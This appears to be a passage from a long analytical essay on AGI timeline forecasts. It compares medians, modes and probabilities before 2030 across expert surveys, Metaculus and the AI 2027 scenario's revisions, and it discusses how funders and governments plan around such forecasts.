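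A combined curve can also be wide because each researcher is unsure, because confident researchers disagree, or both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, attributes about half the variation in its forecasts to each. In the AI Impacts survey, Adamczewski found that a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The narrow band around the curve in Grace and colleagues' graph is a confidence interval for the average, so it doesn't show this disagreement. It shrank between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, not because they agreed more.

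### How far the date moved

The AI Impacts median fell by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. The year by which respondents put the chance of arrival at 10% moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027. Someone preparing for early arrival therefore had much less reason to change plans than the fall in the median implied.

The 2019 survey has an example in the other direction. It included a group of researchers who had also answered in 2016. Their 50% date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, and their chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2030 halved, from 3.2% to 1.6%. Many plans would have been the same before and after, despite how large these changes sound, because the probability by 2030 was already so low.

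Portfolio's figures for the whole AI Impacts series are 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. Grace and colleagues give 2060 for the 2022 survey, but the difference is probably rounding, since AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put the wait at 36.6 years, or early 2059 counting from mid-2022. Across the series, the wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18, with nearly half of the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The researchers' expectations changed by more than the dates suggest, because the dates moved earlier even as time passed.

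### The 2050 that depends on AGI arriving

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff from leading AI companies and policy experts. A separate group is made up of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In spring 2026 they estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does.

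The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the same article instead defines it as AI that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.) The panelists also have to agree that the system qualifies, which could take a while after it exists.

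The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert's 25%, 50% and 75% dates were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. The article's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median and leaves out the condition.

Someone who held both expert views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, because 80% of 50% is 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. This person's unconditional median is the date when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts that date at about 2057. The journalist who writes "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore puts the even-odds date about seven years too early.

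There may be no expert who gave both median answers. The institute took the median of each answer separately, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. An example with three invented panelists shows how this can go wrong.

| | AGI before 2100 | Median date if so | Chance by 2050 if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 2035 | 90% | 86% |
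| Ben | 80% | 2085 | 10% | 8% |
| Cleo | 60% | 2050 | 50% | 30% |
| Group median | 80% | 2050 | 50% | 30% |

The group medians are 80% and 2050, as in the real panel. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance that a 2050 median implies gives 40%, but none of the three panelists believes that, and their median chance of AGI by 2050 is 30%. If ranking the panelists by how probable they think AGI is gave the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it, the same person would be in the middle on both questions and 40% would be right. The real panel presumably falls between these two cases. The institute could calculate that panel's median chance by multiplying each panelist's answers and then taking the median.

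The panel's figures only loosely limit the chance of AGI before 2030. Someone who holds both median views can put it at no more than 20%, their figure for 2039. Spreading that 20% evenly over the years from spring 2026 would put about 6% before 2030, while a lognormal curve through the 25% and 50% dates would put less than 2% before 2030. These two reasonable guesses differ threefold, which is a good reason to ask directly for the probability of AGI before 2030.

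A nearer milestone is based on the length of software tasks AI can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, AI would complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. Superforecasters put the date for a 50% chance at 2028, and the public put it at 2037.

The experts' forecasts on this question appear too slow. Their median forecast for the best result by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the experts are similarly cautious about AGI, their probabilities for early dates are too low, although doing long software tasks is still far from outperforming professionals in every office job.

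### Shares of people

Some published percentages look like probabilities of early arrival but are shares of respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. The figure for the rapid scenario was 23%, but the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* showed that the question was what share of panelists would pick that scenario as the best match, not how likely it was. The institute reworded its report after a reader objected.

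Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, gives the results of an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22% of respondents said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Adding these shares to get a chance of about two-thirds that AGI arrives within five years would be the same mistake, because the total is the share of respondents who chose those answers, not the probability they assign. If every respondent ticked the period containing their median, all of them would choose five years or less if they each put the chance at 60%, and none would if they each put it at 40%. Respondents to a poll like this must also decide for themselves whether to tick the period containing their median or the one they think most likely.

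### Metaculus

Metaculus users enter a whole distribution, so the site doesn't have to build a curve from three points. Its combined curve could supply a mode, a median or a probability by any date, but people usually quote the median. Grace and colleagues, for instance, compare published forecasts by their medians, which range from 2031 for Metaculus to after 3000 for a model based on research insights.

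The Metaculus median was reported as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus listed a median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a less demanding milestone. A headline about "the Metaculus date for AGI" could refer to either milestone.

Metaculus users' median forecasts in July 2026 implied a chance above 50% that weakly general AI would arrive before 2030, and a chance below 50% that the first general AI system would. Estimating these chances more closely requires the spread of each forecast. The crowd curves that Max Harms described in April 2025 peaked well before their medians and had a σ of about 0.9. If both July 2026 curves had that spread, the one for weakly general AI peaked in mid-2027, with about a 71% chance of arrival before 2030, and the one for the first general AI system peaked in spring 2029, with about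 a 26% chance.

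## The AI 2027 forecasts: a record of modes and medians compared

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that *AI 2027* had pushed its forecast back by years. The AI Futures Project replied that the newspapers had compared an old mode with a new median, and published a dated record of its two main forecasters' medians. Readers can use this record to distinguish changes in the forecasters' views from changes in the statistic reported.

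AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a story told in periods of a few months or less. In the story, AI systems can do most of a research engineer's job at the start of 2027 and surpass humans at everything by the end of that year. Many readers took the year in the title as the authors' prediction.

### Why the story is set in 2027

Kokotajlo's median for AGI (roughly what the group now calls TED-AI) was 2027 when he and Lifland began drafting in early 2024. Lifland recalled Kokotajlo's reasons in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely begun to train it on those. He also knew of no benchmark that seemed likely to remain unsolved beyond 2027.

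In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mainly, he said, because of the argument Lifland and Jurkovic were developing about the gaps between mastering a benchmark and replacing a top engineer. The team considered setting the story a year later as well. Kokotajlo later explained that this would have taken a lot of time without changing the story's implications, and that they would have done it if their modelling had made 2027 look implausible. The story kept the 2027 date, which was no longer his median but was still his mode, the year he thought most likely.

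The other authors mostly expected AGI later. At publication, Lifland's median was 2031 for AGI and 2030 for the superhuman coder. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) put the medians of the rest of the team, including his own, later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. A contributor who replied to Max Harms's review for MIRI had a median in the second half of 2028, but found the story's pace of progress close to the one they thought most likely. Lifland has since said that most of the authors' modes were 2027 or 2028.

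The story followed Kokotajlo's dates because it was meant to represent his view, and the team preferred one person to have the final say. Lifland now thinks it would have been reasonable to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's.

Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". He presumably meant that about 80% of the probability was on slower outcomes, which makes 2027 roughly the 20th percentile of the arrival date. So 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, his former median, and an early percentile for the team as a whole.

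The speed of events within the story is a separate statistic. AI 2027 calls one year from research engineer to superhuman AI "roughly our median guess", and adds that progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, progress that started in January 2027 would reach superhuman AI in late 2031.

Kokotajlo's median of 2028 means he thought AGI by the end of 2027 was less than 50% likely, but none of these dates gives his exact probability. A lognormal curve that starts in April 2025, peaks in mid-2027 and has its median in mid-2028 puts it at 39%. In an online comment that must date from before August 2025, Kokotajlo gave his median more exactly as the end of 2028, which would lower the figure to about a third.

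### Two forecasters' medians

Lifland assembled the record from old public statements and from memory. The table gives medians for AGI. The last row is calculated from the group's statement that both medians for TED-AI had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, drafting begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
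| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

While Lifland and Kokotajlo worked on the story, their medians moved closer together. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Lifland's moved seven years earlier and Kokotajlo's moved one year later. Both then moved later over the rest of 2025. Lifland changed his partly because of corrections to the timelines model, some of which followed from an outside critic's review. The two versions of the corrected model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder, but still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

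Kokotajlo's record goes back to 2018, but his early medians are reconstructions. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which AI Futures Project guesses meant a median of about 2070. In early 2020 he raised that probability to 40%, and the group's estimate of his median moved twenty years earlier, to about 2050. Both medians fall after 2040, a period his forecasts didn't describe, so his probabilities by 2040 are firmer evidence.

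Some entries also use milestones other than AGI. The November 2020 median of 2030 refers to a "point of no return", and one of the entries for 2027 estimates when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. If one treats them all as AGI forecasts, Kokotajlo's median went from 2030 in late 2020 down to 2027 and back to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Because the date was nearly the same five years later, the forecast wait was about half as long.

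### The comparison the newspapers made

The newspaper stories appeared after AI Futures Project released its new forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. In its January correction, the group distinguished three statistics.

These were the modal year, the median arrival date and the arrival date with median parameters. A forecaster's overall judgement, which the group calls "all-things-considered", has a mode and a median but not the third date, because that date comes from a single run of a model.

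A forecaster's overall judgement can also be earlier or later than the model's output. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier, so his two medians were about three years closer together. He thought the model made the last stretch too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

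According to the correction, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror each compared the old modal year with the new model's date for median parameters. They presented that date as Kokotajlo's, but it came from Lifland's parameters, which the model's website displayed by default. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. The forecasters admitted that they had made it easy to confuse the two statistics by not reporting their old medians or new modes prominently. They have since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

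Readers can still make the mistake when an article calls 2027 a "most likely" year. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* called it that and added that some of the authors had longer timelines. A careful reader can tell from this that the old date was a mode, but also needs the old median to work out the delay.

Kokotajlo's own dates for AGI allow three comparisons. The new mode is the one Ord read off his early-2026 curve.

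| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | about 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

The last comparison combines the change in his forecast with the gap that already existed between his mode and his median. The figure of two and a half years comes from reading "2028" as mid-2028, as the group usually does. If he meant the end of 2028, as in his online comment, the delay was two years.

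Almost all of that delay came from Kokotajlo becoming less confident of fast progress. He said in November 2025 that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. If nothing had happened for nine months and he had kept his April 2025 curve, the passage of time would have moved his median by only a week or two.

The newspapers were right that he had put back his forecast, and the correct figure for the change is sizeable. Lognormal curves fitted to his modes and medians suggest that his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 fell from 39% to 14%, and his probability before 2030 from 73% to 40%. His mode moved by only one year, which badly understates this change. His forecast became wider as well as later, with σ rising from about 0.6 to 0.8, and for a given median, a wider lognormal forecast has a mode closer to the present.

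### Earlier again in 2026

Three months later, in April 2026, the group's forecasts moved the other way. The update mainly concerned the Automated Coder, the earlier and easier of the group's two milestones.

| Median for the Automated Coder | Before the update | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

(Lifland's notes from December had put his median nearer the middle of 2032.)

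Kokotajlo's forecasts for TED-AI and the Automated Coder each moved about a year and a half earlier. Comparing his December 2030 date for TED-AI with his mid-2028 date for the Automated Coder would overstate the shift as two and a half years, because the dates are for different milestones.

AI Futures Project attributed the change to faster progress in AI coding than it had expected. METR had revised its measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had continued the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time for task length from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half.

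Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a human three years, with 80% success. He also lowered this requirement to one year after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

Both changes matter. If the milestone were ten doublings away, a doubling time of four months instead of five and a half would bring it 15 months closer. Dividing the required task length by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months at the faster rate. Kokotajlo's model isn't a plain exponential, so these figures won't add up to his actual revision. Part of that revision also came from his judgement of what the milestone requires, which can't be settled by measuring a trend.

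Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI before 2030 crossed 50% twice in a year. It was above 50% in April 2025, when his median was 2028, and below it in January 2026, when his median was December 2030. By April 2026 it was above 50% again, with a median of about mid-2029. A ministry that needed better-than-even odds before acting would have changed its mind twice over that period, while one that acted at 20% would probably have had no reason to.

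In August 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier again and used two new methods to forecast the Automated Coder. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, and the other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that these two methods and the older one, based on task length, gave him nearly the same answer. He chose the inputs to all three, however, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but accepts that it may have unconsciously favoured inputs that fit its existing views.

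They also estimated that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in the AI 2027 story. At 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo gave this a little weight, so he set his date one month earlier than the model's.

Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time and gave it as probabilities by fixed dates. The model's probability that the Automated Coder would arrive was 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

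The August dates are hard to compare with the April ones because they are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This condition would move the median earlier for an author who had previously allowed for government intervention, even without new evidence about AI. Some authors had already been assuming it, so it doesn't affect their medians.

For the same reason, newspapers could make a mistake similar to January's. The August forecasts assume that no government slows AI development. If one does and the milestone comes late, the forecasts will not have been wrong, but anyone who remembers only the date will think they were.

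### Should a scenario name the most likely year?

Lifland defended the choice of 2027 in an online discussion in 2026. A reader had asked why the story wasn't set in 2029 or 2030, when the authors' medians were 2028 and 2031, and found it slightly disingenuous to pick the most likely year. Lifland replied that the mode seemed fine to him if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about using it.

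Kokotajlo's 2027 meets the first condition. On the lognormal curve for April 2025, mid-2027 is his 27th percentile and the end of 2027 is his 39th. The mode of a lognormal forecast fails the condition when σ is greater than about 1.04, because it then falls below the 15th percentile. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had a σ of about 1.1, estimated from its 10th percentile and median, so its mode would fail. The condition is also loose, since a date at the 15th percentile meets it but has an 85% chance of passing without the event.

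AI 2027 disclosed the difference in its first footnote, which gave Kokotajlo's later median. Kokotajlo also mentioned that median in an interview with the journalist Kevin Roose, and Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the title and web address contained only 2027, and the note on the main page explaining that this was a modal year dates from November 2025. Kokotajlo said he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it. The newspaper reports came out two months after the note, so disclosure that is enough for a careful reader evidently doesn't reach everyone who hears the title.

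Another participant defended the 2027 date because it made the story concrete. They argued that someone who expects a project to take six months might describe only four months of work when asked to list the steps, because the other two are for delays that can't be named in advance. The four-month version is easier to follow and criticise. On this view, the 2027 story described things going roughly as expected, while the 2028 and 2031 dates allowed for delays that were individually unexpected.

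This is a good reason to write a story without invented delays, but a weaker reason to put that story's date in the title. Some delay is likely even if no particular delay is, so the most likely steps add up to a date that is too early. The same participant said the six-month figure is more useful for planning.

Others valued the early date as a warning. If a serious danger might arrive much sooner than people think, it can be prudent to tell them so even when the chance is below 50%. Decision theory supports this, because someone for whom preparing too late is worse than preparing too early should look at an early percentile. But an early warning needs a probability, and a mode doesn't supply one. "There is about a one-in-three chance of this by the end of 2027" would have given the same warning and left the forecasters less open to criticism if it didn't happen by then.

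The critics mainly worry about what happens if 2027 passes without the predicted events. One thought the title gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. The reader who had questioned the date expected people to say that the "tech-bro idiots" were always wrong and to miss the point of the warning, and would have preferred a date between 2028 and 2030 to keep the story relevant for longer.

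These figures come from the lognormal curves fitted to Kokotajlo's dates. Using a different forecast could change the estimate of how much a later date would have helped.

| Year in the title | Chance that the year ends without AGI, as of April 2025 | As of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 61% | 86% |
| 2028 | 41% | 73% |
| 2030 | 17% | 50% |

When the story came out, Kokotajlo's own forecast supported the critics. Moving the title to 2030 would have cut the risk of the title's year passing before the forecast came true from about three in five to one in six. Under his forecast nine months later, the 2030 title would have had only an even chance of proving right. A later date lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because the forecaster's whole distribution may move.

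The year in AI 2027's title would matter if AI looked ordinary in 2027 but extraordinary in 2029, an outcome to which Kokotajlo's forecasts gave a good deal of probability. One commenter overlooked this case in arguing that the year would hardly matter. The commenter reasoned that nobody would hold the date against the authors if AI was plainly no longer a normal technology by the end of 2027, and that if it still looked like one, the title "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism.

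2027 hasn't begun, so nobody knows how the public will react when the year passes. The headlines of January 2026 suggest that some of the damage comes earlier, when the forecaster revises the date. That supports the critics' view that people hear a named year as a promise, though a title with 2030 in it might have produced similar headlines after the next revision. Several people in these discussions believe the short, dated title also had a benefit, which was to win the story far more readers, but nobody has compared it with another title.

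Kokotajlo has partly accepted the criticism. The team chose the name using an internal survey, in which he ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. In hindsight, he thinks only the third would have been better than *AI 2027*. A colleague from the same forum objected that the third title would have misdescribed a story mostly about how AI reaches superintelligence.

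When another reader proposed renaming the scenario "If AI was 2027", Kokotajlo thought the change had significant drawbacks and would only repeat what the authors had said from the beginning, but he didn't rule it out. He preferred to publish several scenarios with different dates, and said in 2025 that the group was working on an "AI 2032" based on Lifland's median. Scenarios set five years apart would show the uncertainty even to people who don't read footnotes, although each would still need a stated probability.

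## What planners have used, and the case for the probability before 2030

The AI Futures Project had to choose a date for a title, but funders, careers advisers and governments have to decide where to put money and staff. Those who have explained their decisions usually cite a chance, or just a possibility, that AI will arrive within some number of years, rather than a median.

### One chance in ten within twenty years

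The most explicit example is from May 2016, when the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky set out the forecast behind that decision in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

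Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that the figure would be at least 1%. He thought that without the 10% estimate, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority.

A lower bound is much easier for a forecaster to justify than a median. Karnofsky thought the only defensible position on dates was very high uncertainty, but he didn't need a central date to argue that the chance was too large to neglect. Under the threshold rule, a 10% chance justifies any preparation that costs less than a tenth of the loss it would avoid. Karnofsky, however, used 10% to define a "nontrivial likelihood", not as a ratio of costs to losses.

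He admitted that his evidence was thin. In a 2014 survey, leading AI researchers had named the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. Their median answer was 2024 and their mean was 2034, both within his 20 years. He suspected that most of them had answered without much thought, so he relied more on long conversations with three fairly junior researchers who were his friends, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

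By 2021 Open Philanthropy had commissioned or written several long reports on AI timelines to guide its grants. Karnofsky combined them into a fuller forecast in *AI Timelines*.

| Method | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2060 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cost of training an AI as large as a human brain | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
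| How long people have tried, and how much they have invested, without success | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

These methods differ far more in their median dates than in their probabilities by 2036. The first two give medians of about 2060 and 2055, while the third gives only a 20% chance this century and so has no median before 2100. All three put the chance by 2036 at between 8% and 20%. A funder that wanted to know whether that chance was around 10% or more could act without deciding which method was right.

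Karnofsky's figure for 2036 was still "more than 10%" in 2021, although five of the original 20 years had passed. A constant yearly chance that gives 10% over 20 years gives less than 8% over 15, so his implied yearly chance had risen slightly, if one reads his lower bounds as estimates. Open Philanthropy later summarised the 2016 forecast as a more than 10% chance by 2036, which leaves out how confident he was in it.

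Some readers wanted to wait for a mature field of experts to agree before acting. Karnofsky replied that no such field existed. He compared the situation to a slow-motion pandemic and said every extra year of action was valuable. He also argued that a funder that always waits for consensus will never be among the first to act on anything important.

### "Within the next few years"

Recent decisions involve much more money but come with fewer numerical forecasts. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. One reason it gives is that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they previously thought, "potentially within the next few years", but it gives no probability for this.

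The forecast is only part of the reason for the increase. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donations to AI safety, and wants organisations to be big enough to spend the money well. It thinks money is worth more to them today than in two years because they need time to hire and plan. That would be true even if AI were unlikely to arrive before 2040. Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work is worthwhile under long timelines too. One team plans specifically for arrival within the next few years, while the others hedge across different dates.

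Shorter timelines have more clearly changed how the staff spend their time. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they have moved towards finding people to fill gaps where no good applications had come in. This takes more staff time per dollar, and they closed an open call for proposals to make room for it.

In 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours decided to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, and described this as a bet that might not pay off. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* calls AGI by 2030 "plausible" and "far from guaranteed", without giving a number. Benjamin Todd, of 80,000 Hours, gave numbers in an article the strategy drew on. He thought it clearly overconfident to put the chance before 2030 below 10%. His own estimate for transformative effects by around then was roughly 50%, though it could be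 anywhere from 30% to 80% depending on the day. "Plausible" could describe any probability in that range, so it is precise enough for an organisation that would act on a 10% chance but not for one that would act only at 40%.

Governments also make decisions that depend on when AI arrives, such as the American export controls on advanced chips. In his essay for Forethought, Ord writes that the White House considered the danger that the controls would push China to build its own chip industry, but was focused on shorter timelines. That industry won't be ready if AI arrives soon, but by 2035 China will have had 13 years to catch up, and the controls may have helped it. Ord doesn't report any probability that officials used. The probability of early arrival was not enough to judge this policy, because the policy may do harm if AI arrives late.

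### Earthquakes and moving windows

Engineers already plan for rare disasters using the probability that one occurs within a fixed period. Eurocode 8, the European standard for buildings in earthquake zones, recommends designing ordinary buildings not to collapse in shaking that has a 10% chance of occurring within 50 years. If the yearly chance is constant, shaking that strong comes once every 475 years on average, and the median wait is about 329 years. Both are much longer than 50 years, so an engineer who planned around either would leave out the reinforcement.

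This supports using a probability rather than a central date, but it doesn't support using 2030. The engineer's 50 years is roughly how long an ordinary building should last, counted from the start of the building's life. For less serious damage, the standard uses a window of 10 years. A window that ends on a fixed date shrinks as the date approaches. The period before 2030 is a little over three years in October 2026 and will be one year by January 2029, which is too short for most preparations.

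Engineers also have better evidence. They can estimate from past earthquakes how often strong shaking occurs, whereas transformative AI has never arrived anywhere.

Ord illustrates a different mistake with a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Ord fears that ministers will treat a wide AI forecast the same way and pick whichever date in the range suits them. A minister given "2027 to 2050" can choose 2045, for example. A stated probability such as "20% before 2030" makes this harder, because the minister must then explain why 20% is too low to act on.

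### Why 2030?

The practical argument for using the probability before 2030 is that some preparations have to start now. As of October 2026, work on a safeguard with a three-year lead time must begin almost at once for it to be ready before 2030. A ministry given a median in the 2030s could put the decision off, even when the chance of needing the safeguard before 2030 is high enough to justify the cost.

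The world would also be poorly prepared for AI that arrived early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers full automation of AI research by the end of 2027. In that scenario, governments and most industries outside software would still make only limited use of AI. The US government would have made no major investment in AI safety research, and countries would have no binding agreement on transformative AI. 80,000 Hours adds that people can influence AGI more easily now, before laws and norms have settled.

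Both arguments would also apply to 2029 or 2031, but Todd's case is more specific to 2030. He argued in early 2025 that AI was improving quickly because computing power and the number of researchers were growing very quickly, and that neither could keep growing at that rate for long after 2030.

Todd expected the biggest training runs to cost about $10 billion by 2028, which the largest technology companies could afford. The next tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions, and the one after that trillions. He estimated that AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times more of them, but 50 times more would be a huge challenge. Research staff were also a limit. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and each new discovery tends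 to be harder than the last.

Todd concluded that growth would probably slow at some point between 2028 and 2032 unless AI had become good enough to do much of the research itself. He calculated that if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew by 50% a year rather than tripling, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years instead of two and a half.

If he is right, the chance of arrival in any given year should be high until about 2030 and then fall. The probability before 2030 would then be especially informative, because it would roughly be the chance that AI transforms everything soon rather than remaining a useful tool for a long time.

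### Does the chance really drop after 2030?

In Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, the chance that TED-AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, declines only gradually. His group also allows for a slowdown, so his curve should reflect an argument like Todd's. These yearly figures are averages calculated from his probabilities of arrival by different dates.

| Period | Chance per year |
|---|---|
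| Early 2026 to January 2029 | about 11% |
| January 2029 to December 2030 | about 17% |
| December 2030 to January 2033 | about 13% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | about 10% |

The chance of TED-AI arriving in a given year peaks around 2030, as Todd's argument would suggest, but in the mid-2030s it is still almost as high as it is now. Someone who accepted this forecast and reached 2030 without seeing TED-AI would therefore have little reason to relax.

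Events since early 2025 support both parts of Todd's argument. Companies have found more money than the limits he described might have suggested. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the four companies' planned investment was 77% higher than in 2025. That investment covers everything they build, not a single training run. At the same growth rate, they would invest about $4 trillion in 2029 and $7 trillion in 2030. The limit may be further away than it looked, but spending can't grow this fast for long unless AI brings in enormous revenue.

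*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled from $6 billion in 2024. Coefficient Giving cites AI companies' revenue growth as one reason its head of AI safety grants now expects transformative AI sooner.

AI systems have also improved faster than Todd projected. He extrapolated that by the end of 2026 they would manage software tasks that take a person about six hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) already put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, for tasks it completes half the time, though METR warns that its tests are unreliable beyond that length. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.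 Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so they are weak evidence of how close AI is to replacing researchers.

So growth in spending still seems likely to slow around the end of the decade or soon after, but it seems more likely than it did in 2025 that AI will help make up for the slowdown. Neither point is a reason to choose 2030 over 2032 as the dividing line. A war could also interrupt progress early without making late arrival less likely. In February 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. Todd thought an invasion would probably cut off the supply of AI chips until companies built new factories elsewhere.

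Ord agrees that growth in computing power may slow, but draws the opposite lesson, which is to keep investing in projects that need a decade. In a July 2026 interview, he pointed out that much of the early growth came from spending more and from switching existing chip factories to AI, and that companies can't do either indefinitely. He gave this as one reason AGI may be more than a decade away.

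### Planning for 2035 as well

Ord objects to planning around any single number. After dividing Kokotajlo's forecast into presidential terms, he warns that a planner who treated the most likely term as certain would neither hedge against AI coming sooner nor take advantage of its coming later. A planner who looked only at the probability before 2030 would hedge against early AI but could still fail to take advantage of a later arrival, even though more than a third of Kokotajlo's probability lies after January 2033.

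Late arrival would change the problem as well as leave more time to solve it. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead the field, perhaps after a financial crash has ruined the current leaders. China may have invaded Taiwan. AI may have pushed unemployment above 10% and made voters much keener on regulation. Plans that rely on today's companies and politicians could then fail, while ideas that seem politically impossible now might succeed. Ord therefore recommends spending less time on daily AI news and being less willing to compromise one's values to please whoever is currently in charge.

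He advises governments, academics and civil society to do more to hedge against early arrival. He thinks people who already work on AI safety are hedging heavily and may even be betting on early arrival, though he says he can't be sure without seeing everyone's work. He thinks they should keep more projects that take five years or longer, such as founding a research field or training students. The five-year book loses only about a fifth of its value on his forecast. In the July interview he added that even a project that lost half its value could be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives.

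Ord takes his examples from his own career. In 2009, he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined. He also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. Both projects succeeded before AGI arrived, so they show how much long projects can achieve but not how often they will be finished in time.

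Early arrival might not waste unfinished research either. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* raises the possibility that AI agents could complete long research projects that people begin now. Someone who expected AI agents to finish the work would choose somewhat different projects from someone who expected people to finish it.

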